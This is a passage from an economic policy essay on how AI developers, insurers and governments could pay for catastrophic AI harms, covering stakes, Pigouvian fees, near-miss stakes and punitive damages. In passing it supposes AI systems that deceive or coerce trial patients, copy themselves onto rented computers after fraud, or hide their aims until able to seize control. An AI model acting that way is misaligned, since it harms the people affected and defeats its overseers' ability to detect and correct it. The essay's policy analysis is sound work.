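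Their target is a judgment, and it depends on competitors cooperating within about four years. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they know the market well but would also profit from its growth. Money does not seem to be the main obstacle, since a $5 billion policy would be less than 1% of either broker's reinsurance total, and reinsurers currently have more capital than they can easily use.

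Trout and colleagues think that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars from a single AI catastrophe would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. That is well below what insurers paid after Katrina. The lower figure seems reasonable because insurers have collected premiums for hurricanes for generations but have barely started charging for AI risk.

Beyond that level, Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the cover. They accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that covering smaller disasters with similar causes could help control that risk. For example, an insurer that would lose $5 billion if someone used an AI model to start a small epidemic would have good reason to check the model's safeguards before anyone used the model to start a larger epidemic.

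## How much loss companies and governments can absorb

If private insurers can handle only tens of billions of dollars, AI companies or governments would have to provide most of any larger stake. The largest companies have far less money to post than their market value, which is the total price of shares that belong to their shareholders. In November 2026 Apple had a market value of $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

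### Cash, equity, profit and market value

A company's cash is what it could pay within days. Its equity is what it owns minus what it owes, and much of what it owns may be buildings and computer chips that take months to sell. Profit is what it earns in a year after costs. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it depends mostly on the profits investors expect in later years.

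These measures differ widely for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It earned $26.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that pace, its market value of about $3.6 trillion equals 34 years of profit. But that quarter it spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other long-term investments, 21% more than its operations brought in, and raised $41 billion by selling shares and notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). To post a $20 billion stake as well, it would have had to use its savings or borrow more.

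Alphabet's equity also depends on the value of its shares in other AI companies. Alphabet gained $99 billion in the second quarter from its shares in SpaceX, Anthropic and others, then lost $8.7 billion on such holdings in the third, according to *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Alphabet would be a poor guarantor for Anthropic, because a disaster that ruined Anthropic would cost Alphabet money too.

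Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge that used no cash, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic had borrowed money that lenders could exchange for shares, and when the shares became more valuable, accounting rules treated the increase as a loss. The operating loss for the third quarter, which excludes this charge, was $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

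Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger constraint. They total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $214 billion of this is in contracts that Anthropic may be able to end or that have unmet conditions, but some contracts require payment even for unused computers. If a disaster drove its customers away, Anthropic would still owe money under those contracts, and its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever cash was left. A stake posted beforehand would protect the victims' share.

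Subtracting the next year's commitments from Anthropic's $146.6 billion leaves $77 billion. New revenue will pay for some of those commitments, and in November the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. A stake in the tens of billions therefore looks possible, though it would leave Anthropic less to spend on growth.

OpenAI publishes less about its finances because its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. In October 2025 its employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list in 2027, which would require full public accounts. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover legal claims, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). This "self-insurance" makes payment more certain but gives the company no additional money.

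### Why market value disappears in a disaster

Share prices can fall sharply even when nobody has been hurt. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% within hours of third-quarter results that disappointed investors. The company had about 12 billion shares, so it lost roughly $420 billion of market value, nearly three times all the cash and credit Anthropic had.

An AI catastrophe would severely damage the company responsible. Governments might order it to switch off its models, and customers might leave even without such an order. Trout writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that the assets of AI startups are mostly know-how and skilled people. Creditors cannot seize employees, who can leave for a competitor at once under California law.

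A company can try to pay its debts by selling new shares, but investors will pay only what the business is worth after the disaster. If its market value was V and a fraction f of that has disappeared, the most it can raise is

(1 − f) × V,

and only by giving the new investors the whole company. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. After a 90% fall it could raise at most $175 billion, and after a 99% fall only $17.5 billion.

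In late 2018, equipment owned by the Californian electricity company PG&E started a wildfire that killed 85 people. The company's share price fell by more than 80% within about ten weeks, and it filed for bankruptcy, citing possible fire liabilities of $30 billion. It later agreed to give victims $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares, so the value of their compensation depended partly on its share price.

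### What BP survived

BP is the best-known example of a large company surviving an enormous liability. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP eventually paid more than $60 billion for the clean-up, fines and compensation, which was nearly four times its 2009 profit and about 60% of its equity.

BP's share price fell by more than half in about ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, cutting roughly $100 billion from its market value. A regulator who had relied on that value as security would have lost much of it just when it was needed. BP survived by suspending its dividend, selling oilfields and other assets, and spreading out its payments. It set up a $20 billion compensation fund but paid the money in over several years, with American assets as collateral. A 2015 settlement gave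 it up to 18 years to pay most of another $20 billion.

BP could not have posted $60 billion before drilling the well, because it had only about $8 billion in cash at the end of 2009. A company can survive a loss much larger than it could post in advance if its business keeps earning money. BP still had oilfields in other countries and customers for its gasoline, but an AI company whose main product had caused a catastrophe might have nothing left to sell.

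BP also chose, under heavy political pressure, to waive a legal cap on what it owed. American law limited its liability for economic losses to $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. A stake would have made payments above that cap less dependent on the company's willingness to pay.

### Are the leading AI developers judgment-proof?

Trout (2025) considered whether AI developers could pay damages of $20 billion, about the most insurance any company seems able to buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had equity and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Many startups probably could not. Trout thought Anthropic might be an exception, because it could raise more money if its investors stayed confident.

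Anthropic has since grown so much that the exception looks stronger. The paper put its yearly revenue at about $2 billion and its value at $60 billion. By late 2026 its quarterly revenue was more than eight times that yearly figure, and $20 billion was about a seventh of its available funds. The paper also considers xAI safer because it was backed by Elon Musk, whose fortune was then $374 billion. But shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so victims would have depended on Musk choosing to pay.

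Friedman reaches the opposite conclusion because he has much larger harms in mind, such as another pandemic on the scale of Covid. Both can be right:

| Liability | Compared with Anthropic's cash and credit | Compared with its market value |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion, its copyright settlement | 1% | 0.1% |
| $20 billion, Trout's test | 14% | 1% |
| $60 billion, Deepwater Horizon | 41% | 3% |
| $125 billion, Hurricane Katrina | 85% | 7% |
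| $16 trillion, Covid in the United States | 109 times | 9 times |

Trout also argues that being judgment-proof matters less than economists usually assume. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. The standard model counts only the money a company has now, but owners also care about future profits, and leaders care about things other than money. Trout considers the race for market share a more serious problem.

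Future profits strengthen a company's incentive to be careful, but only up to a point. Anthropic's market value is a rough measure of its future profits. A precaution that lowered the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000 would prevent $1.6 billion of harm on average. Even if the catastrophe would wipe out the company, the precaution would save shareholders only $175 million on average, about a ninth as much.

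A stake would add little to the owners' caution about a catastrophe that would destroy the company anyway. It would be a stronger deterrent against accidents the company would survive, especially those the company might otherwise avoid paying for.

Friedman proposes making other AI companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Each would contribute according to how risky its work was, judged by measures such as computing power and revenue. This would give competitors a reason to watch each other, and it would raise much more than one company could. But Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic have a combined market value of less than $13 trillion, which is short of Friedman's $16 trillion. A catastrophe caused by one of them would also lower the value of all four.

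### Taxing and borrowing

Governments can raise far more than companies because they can tax. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, slightly more than Apple's market value, and it can expect similar revenue every year. But it spent about $7 trillion, so to pay a large claim it would have to raise taxes, cut other spending or borrow. Governments worldwide collect roughly 30% of output, or $38 trillion a year, and most of that also goes to pensions, schools, armies and interest.

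Governments already owe a great deal. According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the world's public debt passed $100 trillion in 2024, and in October 2025 the IMF forecast that it would exceed a year of world output by 2029. Lenders do not stop lending at any fixed ratio of debt to output. Japan, which borrows in its own currency and mostly from its own people and institutions, has gone on borrowing with debts of more than two years' output. Greece, which owed euros it could not print, defaulted in 2012 with debts of about 1.7 years' output.

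A government can also promise more than it can afford. In 2008 Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts, more than twice its annual GDP. The banks' losses were only a fraction of that sum, but two years later Ireland needed emergency loans from the European Union and the IMF. A small country that guaranteed an AI company's stake could end up needing similar loans.

Covid shows how much governments can raise in an emergency. By September 2021, according to the IMF, they had announced about $17 trillion in support, or about a fifth of world output in 2020. Nearly $11 trillion was extra spending and forgone taxes, and the rest was mainly guarantees and loans that borrowers might repay. The United States alone approved roughly $4.6 trillion.

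Governments have borrowed even more during wars. In 1943 the US government borrowed the equivalent of more than a quarter of the country's annual output, a share that would be around $8 trillion today. But American factories were intact and running at full capacity. A catastrophe that killed many workers or destroyed the power grid would also reduce the income a government could tax.

### Why printing money does not help much

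A government with its own currency can always print enough money to pay a debt in that currency. But printing money does not produce the goods people want to buy with it. Suppose a disaster destroys half of a country's wheat, and the government gives every family enough new money to buy as much bread as before. There is still only half as much bread, so its price rises until families can buy no more than that.

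New money can still change who gets the bread. If the government gives the money only to people who lost their homes, they can outbid everyone else. People with savings or fixed wages bear the cost, much as if the government had taxed them.

Printing money can increase output when people and machines are idle because customers have stopped spending. That was partly the case in 2020, when many healthy workers could not do their jobs and support payments kept their employers in business. The US Federal Reserve roughly doubled its holdings, from about $4 trillion to nearly $9 trillion, by creating money to buy government bonds and other assets. American inflation later peaked at 9.1%, though shortages and high energy prices also contributed. Creating money could not have restored those workers' output if a catastrophe had killed them.

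Taxation has a similar limit. The more people a catastrophe harms, the less a government can spread the loss. It can rebuild one flooded town by taxing the rest of the country, but if every town floods, it has to tax the victims to pay for their own compensation.

Governments may have to pay even if they never promised to. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a government cannot credibly say it will refuse to help disaster victims or rescue an essential industry, so it already bears some of the risk. Trout adds that this does not apply to existential risks, for which governments are also judgment-proof. After extinction there would be no taxpayers, lenders or central bankers.

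### Comparing the harm with the money available

The table divides each harm figure by four amounts: Aon's estimate of global reinsurance capital, Apple's market value, a year of US federal revenue, and global wealth. The first three rows cover harms that most people would survive, and the last four are estimates for extinction.

| Harm figure | Reinsurance capital ($800 billion) | Apple's market value ($5.1 trillion) | US federal revenue ($5.2 trillion) | World wealth ($600 trillion) |
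|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion, Hurricane Katrina | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| $3.5 trillion, Lloyd's cyberattack scenario | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.006 |
| $16 trillion, Covid in the United States | 20 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| $600 trillion, everything people own | 750 | 118 | 115 | 1 |
| $19 quadrillion, everyone alive at the value based on world income | 24,000 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 32 |
| $116 quadrillion, everyone alive at the American value | 145,000 | 23,000 | 22,000 | 193 |
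| $5 quintillion, 100 trillion future lives at $50,000 each | 6.3 million | 980,000 | 960,000 | 8,300 |

A $125 billion stake would be expensive but possible for the richest technology companies. Tying up that money would cost $3.75 billion a year at the earlier rate of 3%. Alphabet could probably borrow enough to post it. Anthropic would have to tie up most of its cash and credit, including money it needs for computing.

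No company could post $3.5 trillion. Even Apple could not turn most of its market value into cash, because its share price would collapse if it tried to sell that many new shares. Large governments could promise such a sum together, and their response to Covid suggests they could raise even $16 trillion over a year or two. Setting it aside in advance would be much harder. At the same rate, a $16 trillion stake would cost $480 billion a year, about 9% of US federal revenue.

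A $600 trillion stake would require everyone to hand over their homes, savings and businesses, and nobody would be left to buy them for cash. The larger figures exceed everything people own, so companies and governments could not cover them however they split the burden. Pledging future income would not help, because extinction would end that income.

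## Staking the expected harm instead of the full loss

Nobody could post a $19 quadrillion stake, but a company that creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction causes $19 billion of expected harm. Charging the company for this expected harm, pH (the probability p times the full loss H), reduces the sum to one that the richest technology companies could afford.

The charge is also fair to companies with very different risks. A company that pays pH covers the full expected harm it imposes on others, so it will go ahead only if it expects to earn more than that. A full stake would have closed the drug factory, which instead pays $19,000 and stays open. A project with a 1% chance of causing extinction still faces a charge that nobody could pay.

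The table gives the expected harm for three harm figures. Amounts in bold exceed the $800 billion of capital that Aon counts in the reinsurance industry.

| Harm figure | One in a million | One in 10,000 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion, everything people own | $600 million | $60 billion | **$6 trillion** |
| $19 quadrillion, everyone alive at the value based on world income | $19 billion | **$1.9 trillion** | **$190 trillion** |
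| $116 quadrillion, everyone alive at the American value | $116 billion | **$11.6 trillion** | **$1.16 quadrillion** |

The probability affects the charge more than the price of a life does. Moving from the lowest harm figure to the highest multiplies the charge by about 190, while moving from the first column to the last multiplies it by 10,000.

One objection is that a company may earn only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose an AI system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction would bring $5 trillion of benefits, of which its developer would earn $500 billion. Charging the developer for the expected harm of $1.9 trillion would stop the project, even though the total benefits are larger. Weil would have the government reward such benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make the company pay for the risk. The government would then have to estimate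 the benefits as well as the risk.

### Why a stake of pH is too small

It is tempting to have the company post pH as a bond and forfeit it if the catastrophe happens. But the company then loses the money only with probability p, so its expected loss is

p × pH = p²H.

The correct amount is pH, so this is too small by a factor of p.

A company with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would post a $1 billion bond and expect to lose only $1 million of it. It would turn down a $5 million precaution that removed the risk, just as the judgment-proof firm with $1 billion in assets did.

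The error grows as the risk shrinks. For a one-in-a-million chance of a $19 quadrillion harm, the company posts $19 billion and expects to forfeit $19,000.

The mistake comes from confusing an insurance premium with the payout. If a $500,000 house has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year, a fair annual premium is $500, but the insurer pays $500,000 if the house burns down. A stake of pH is like a policy that pays only $500 after the fire.

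Such a stake would still have some effect, because tying up money is expensive. At 3% a year, holding $19 billion in escrow costs $570 million, which is 30,000 times the expected forfeiture. If the regulator recalculated the stake whenever the risk changed, a company that halved its risk would save $285 million a year. But if the one-in-a-million risk recurs every year, halving it prevents $9.5 billion of expected harm a year. The stake would therefore act as an annual fee of 3% of the expected harm, when the right fee would equal the full expected harm.

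### A certain fee or a near-miss stake

The simplest fix is to charge the company an upfront, nonrefundable fee equal to the expected harm, pH. The government then collects the money before any catastrophe that might leave no government to collect it, and nobody has to prove afterwards who caused the harm. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to others.

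Unlike a stake equal to the whole harm, the fee requires the regulator to know p. It is also harder to finance than a stake, because an insurer can guarantee a payment that will probably never fall due but has no reason to take on one that is certain. A $116 billion fee would use up most of Anthropic's cash and credit.

The other repair keeps the stake but makes the company forfeit it after a near miss, a smaller harm that shows a catastrophe could have followed. For instance, an AI agent might defraud people of $2 million and use the money to copy itself onto rented computers before engineers shut it down. If a near miss has probability w, the company expects to lose wS, and setting this equal to pH gives

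S = pH / w.

For a one-in-a-million chance of a $19 quadrillion harm, the stake depends on w as follows:

| Probability of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | $38 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | $190 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $1.9 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $19 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $1.9 quadrillion |

No company could post the last three amounts. The near-miss stake is always at least as large as the fee, because w cannot exceed one, but a company that has no near miss gets the stake back.

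If near misses are n times as likely as the catastrophe, the formula becomes S = H / n. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil draws the same conclusion about damages for near misses, which he also calls warning shots. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge companies for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Ten per catastrophe would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. In the AXRP episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he puts the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion. At that limit, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover a $10 trillion harm, but a $19 quadrillion harm would require 1.9 million.

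### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's version doesn't require companies to post money in advance. American courts normally award compensatory damages to make up for the victim's loss, and sometimes add punitive damages. Weil proposes that they add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that reveals a risk of a much larger one. This is meant to "pull forward" what the company would owe for a catastrophe that no court could make it pay for.

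Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's award. Writing D for the award, because S already stands for the stake, it is

D = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect compensation for. In Weil's example, deploying a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, so N is a millionth of the harm from extinction. If that harm is $19 quadrillion, N is $19 billion.

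CP is the compensatory damages owed to this plaintiff, and CT is all the compensable harm the company's conduct was expected to cause. Dividing CP by CT gives the plaintiff's share.

The last two terms, EP and EA, adjust that share according to how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity, which equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

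Weil imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting patients for a trial of a risky drug, so it deceives or coerces them. To see the whole formula at work, suppose the system was also expected to make ordinary dosing errors. Each problem harms 100 patients by $100,000 each, so CT is $20 million and each patient's share is 0.5%. Precautions that halve the deception would cut the extinction risk by 40%, an elasticity of 0.8. For dosing errors the elasticity is 0.2, and the average of the two is 0.5. The awards are then:

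| Patient | Calculation | Punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | $19 billion × 0.005 × 0.8 / 0.5 | $152 million |
| Given the wrong dose | $19 billion × 0.005 × 0.2 / 0.5 | $38 million |

The 200 awards total $19 billion, which is exactly N. The deceived patients get four times as much, although their injuries are no worse, because deception is the better sign of a system that might escape human control.

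The formula also limits the reward for fixes that don't reduce the extinction risk. If the company prevents half of the dosing errors but leaves that risk unchanged, it saves on compensatory damages, but its expected punitive bill stays the same because the formula divides the same N among fewer victims. That bill falls only if the company lowers N or eliminates the compensable harms altogether.

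Weil worries about that last possibility. In a discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he agrees that companies might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe, so he says the formula should put heavy weight on the elasticity. But the elasticities only determine how N is divided among plaintiffs, so they have no effect if there are no plaintiffs left.

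Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* makes a milder form of the p-squared error in a simpler calculation. In its example, an AI system harms 100 patients by $100,000 each, and deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages. But the company pays that $2 billion only if the patients are harmed. If the chance of that was one in ten, the company expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

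The full formula avoids this error if CT is the harm expected in advance. With a one-in-ten chance of $10 million in injuries, CT is $1 million. Each patient then receives $200 million, for a total of $20 billion, which matches the near-miss stake of pH / w. But Weil also suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would bring the error back.

Awards this large would face serious legal obstacles. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensatory damages. An award of $200 million for a $100,000 injury is 2,000 times the compensation. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to remove the malice requirement themselves, but that state legislatures could. Trout and colleagues favor the opposite approach, limiting or barring punitive damages, which they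 say would make AI companies' liability easier to insure.

### Catastrophes without warning

Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the scheme depends on near misses and "would not work" for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce them. If companies and their insurers are confident that no near miss will occur, they won't expect to pay punitive damages.

He does not see strong reasons to expect this. A system might reveal itself because it cares only about finishing one clinical trial, or because it tries to seize control too early and fails. He adds that one probable near miss before the catastrophe would be enough, and that if companies expect to pay damages, they may take enough care that no court ever has to award them.

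One probable near miss is enough only if the company can pay the resulting award. For the one-in-a-million extinction risk, even a near miss with a 50% chance requires an award of $38 billion. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, also objects that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A system that can hide its aims until it is strong enough to succeed would be especially dangerous and especially unlikely to cause a near miss first, so the scheme could fail for the most dangerous systems even if it works well for clumsy ones. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

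### Trout's indemnity fees

Trout's 2024 plan for government insurance doesn't depend on near misses, because it would charge companies in advance. Developers who train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join. They would pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would pay the damages they owed if an otherwise uninsurable disaster happened.

A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster in dollars, and a survey designed to reward honest answers would supply the probabilities. If the survey gave a training run a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and the agency valued extinction at $19 quadrillion, the fee would be $19 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At one in a billion, the fee would be $19 million.

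The indemnity is worthless against extinction, so for that risk the fee is purely a tax. The fee can still make companies careful, because they have to pay it regardless of where the money goes.

Trout would spend the revenue on safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would get $4 million if one company gave $4 million, but $16 million if four companies gave $1 million each, with the government paying the other $12 million. The rule favors research that helps the whole industry, which each company would otherwise prefer to leave for its competitors to fund.

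Trout makes four objections to Weil's plan. It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that are reliably correlated with catastrophes may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of the correlation would vary widely and leave out much of the available information. And an uncertain award after a loosely related accident gives companies so little guidance that they might find good lawyers a less risky investment than safety research.

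The last objection is the most damaging, because a company can more easily ignore a large award that may never come than a fee it has to pay this year. The complaint about poor estimates applies to both plans, since Trout also needs a probability for events that have never happened. Weil argues that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. But the jury can make only limited use of that knowledge, because it must estimate the risk as it appeared at deployment.

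Weil objects to an advance charge because regulators have nothing simple to tax. Two cars that each emit a ton of carbon dioxide do the same damage, but two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A tax on size would fall equally on careful and careless developers. Weil wants a "misalignment tax" on systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

### Pricing dangerous virus research

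Biologists faced a similar problem after 2012, when research groups reported creating strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared it would start one. The US government paused funding for such experiments in 2014 and commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks against the benefits. Gryphon put numbers on the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

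*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed that an independent assessor estimate the expected damage from each project and add it to the project's cost. Reviewers would then decide whether the science was worth the total, as they already do with laboratory equipment and salaries. They are used to comparing projects with vague benefits, and they would no longer have to act as experts on risk.

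Suppose a $1 million experiment has a one-in-10-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. At the OECD's world value of $2.7 million per life, the expected harm is $2.7 million, so the experiment's full cost is $3.7 million. A version with a weakened virus costs $200,000 more to run, so it looks more expensive if the lab isn't charged for expected harm. But it carries a tenth of the risk, which brings its full cost to $1.47 million.

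The researchers suggest two ways to set the charge. The law could require laboratories to buy liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to estimate the risk well. But a severe pandemic would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, so the law would have to cap the liability, and the premium would not reflect any harm above the cap. Alternatively, a public body could calculate the expected harm using the value of a statistical life and collect the charge itself.

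Only the public charge deals well with misuse. If terrorists made a weapon with the help of a published paper, a court might never establish which laboratory was responsible. Even accidents can be hard to attribute. After foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England in 2007, nobody could prove negligence by a specific party, and the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost.

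Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would raise research budgets to offset the new charge. The charge would still encourage safer experiments, as long as a laboratory kept the extra money when it chose one. The total amount of research could stay the same while more of it moved to safer methods.

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie published a revised version of their work the following year as *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017). They warn that penalizing laboratories for reporting accidents and near misses would make everyone less safe, because other laboratories learn from the reports. They suggest ignoring recent accidents when setting the charge, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident.

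This is a strong argument against the near-miss stake. A company that will lose $190 billion if it reports a near miss has a strong incentive not to report it, and an AI developer may be the only one to know that its system tried to deceive its testers. Weil's plan has less of this problem because it relies on injured people who can sue, but some may never learn that an AI system caused their injury.

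### Why the fee has to reward safety

Even a fee of the right size does little for safety if it stays the same when a company becomes more careful. It might lead the company to abandon a project, but it gives the company no financial reason to run the project more safely. Suppose a company owes $19 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, and a $1 billion precaution would halve the risk. If the fee falls to $9.5 billion, the company saves $8.5 billion after the cost of the precaution, but if the fee stays at $19 billion, the company loses the $1 billion it spent.

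The best evidence comes from gas stations. In the late 1980s, new US federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay to clean up leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered owners at a price unrelated to the condition of their tanks. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, and owners there had to buy private insurance, which was cheaper for safer tanks.

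Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in Michigan with those in neighboring states that kept their funds. After the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to those states. Over eight years Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Owners had closed or replaced tanks that were likely to leak.

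The comparison is fairly convincing. A subsidized state fund was cheaper for careful and careless owners alike, so the difference does not come from careful owners choosing private insurance. Hiding a leak was also risky, because failing to report one carried a fine of $11,000 a day. But an insurer can find out whether a tank is bare steel or fiberglass, and records of thousands of past leaks show how much the material affects the risk. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe.

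The American government once got this wrong with nuclear power. It charged plant operators indemnity fees calculated by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. Trout points out that these fees could not have encouraged any precaution except designing a smaller plant.

Trout's plan could repeat the mistake. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and offers a sample survey question about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. If the fee depended only on the answer to that question, a developer that spent $1 billion on safeguards would pay as much as one that spent nothing. Trout mentions individual fees, but experts could set them properly only if they also knew how each developer tested and controlled its models. The virus proposal has a similar trade-off. Farquhar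 and colleagues suggest a single charge for each broad category of experiments to save paperwork, but a laboratory that made its experiment safer would then save money only if the experiment moved into a cheaper category.

In 2025 Trout accepted that insurers may struggle to tell careful AI companies from careless ones, and that premiums might depend mostly on a company's size and industry. Such premiums would still discourage risky activity, which Trout considers valuable because competition probably leads companies to release AI products too quickly and too widely. Insurers can also require particular precautions before covering a company, as cyber insurers do with two-factor authentication. A regulator could similarly cut the fee for companies with safeguards that inspectors can check. Companies would then adopt those safeguards but have little reason to look for better ones.

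## Staking what can be raised and leaving the rest to the state

Setting a fee equal to the expected harm requires estimates of the harm and its probability, and both are disputed. A regulator could instead require the largest stake that a company and its backers can raise, and leave any loss above that to the government. The United States already treats rockets and nuclear reactors roughly this way.

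### A cap of about $200 billion

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI models pay for catastrophes up to a cap, even if they weren't careless, and be required to buy insurance for that amount. A company's liability already stops at what it can pay, which weakens the objection that a cap invites recklessness. Trout would set the cap well above that point, so victims would get more than they could collect from an uninsured company.

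Trout also argues that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only make them do less. Suppose an AI system has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, and all the known precautions together cost $1 billion and lower the chance to 2%. If the developer would owe $200 billion for a disaster, the precautions save it $2 billion on average, so it buys them. Raising the liability to $1 trillion increases the saving to $10 billion, but there are no more precautions to buy. The remaining 2% risk then costs the developer $20 billion on average instead of $4 billion, which may be more than the system would earn.

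Trout offers no data for the $200 billion figure and assumes that developers run out of precautions. But some precautions are worth buying only when liability is higher. With liability capped at $200 billion, a $1 billion safeguard that removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a $16 trillion pandemic saves the developer only $200 million in expected liability. Higher liability would also encourage research into new precautions. If a system's expected harm exceeds its benefits, the developer ought to scale back its activity.

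Trout also argues for a cap because premiums would be prohibitive without one and because AI may bring large benefits to people other than its developers. But the $200 billion cap is already far more than private insurers could cover for a single AI catastrophe, and it is no longer well above what the richest developers could pay. Alphabet has equity in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so the cap might reduce what it owed.

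### Rocket launches

A company that launches a rocket from the United States needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must show that it can pay for the "maximum probable loss". For harm to the public, this is the largest loss that has at least a one-in-10-million chance of happening. For damage to government property, the cut-off is one in 100,000.

Suppose analysts find three ways in which falling debris from a launch could hurt the public:

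| Accident | Chance | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Debris hits a warehouse | 1 in 50,000 | $10 million |
| Debris hits an office building | 1 in 5 million | $90 million |
| Debris hits a full stadium | 1 in a billion | $5 billion |

The company must cover $90 million, because the stadium accident falls below the cut-off. Congress also limited the requirement to what insurers can supply. If M is the maximum probable loss and A is the most insurance that the world market offers at a reasonable cost, the required cover is

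S = the smallest of M, A and $500 million.

In 1988 Congress arranged for the government to pay up to $1.5 billion (about $4 billion in today's prices) above the required cover, provided that lawmakers approve the money. Congress has since extended the arrangement several times without charging launch companies. The company is again responsible for any loss above the government's layer.

This rule still puts a price on life. For decades the FAA counted each casualty as a $3 million loss when it calculated the maximum probable loss. The price matters whenever that loss is below the ceiling.

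Ignoring the stadium barely weakens the company's incentives, because a one-in-a-billion chance of a $5 billion loss is an expected harm of $5. The same chance of extinction, valued at $19 quadrillion, is an expected harm of $19 million. If the chance were just under one in 10 million, the ignored harm would be almost $1.9 billion. A probability cut-off is therefore safe only if there is a limit to how bad the ignored accidents can be.

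### Nuclear reactors

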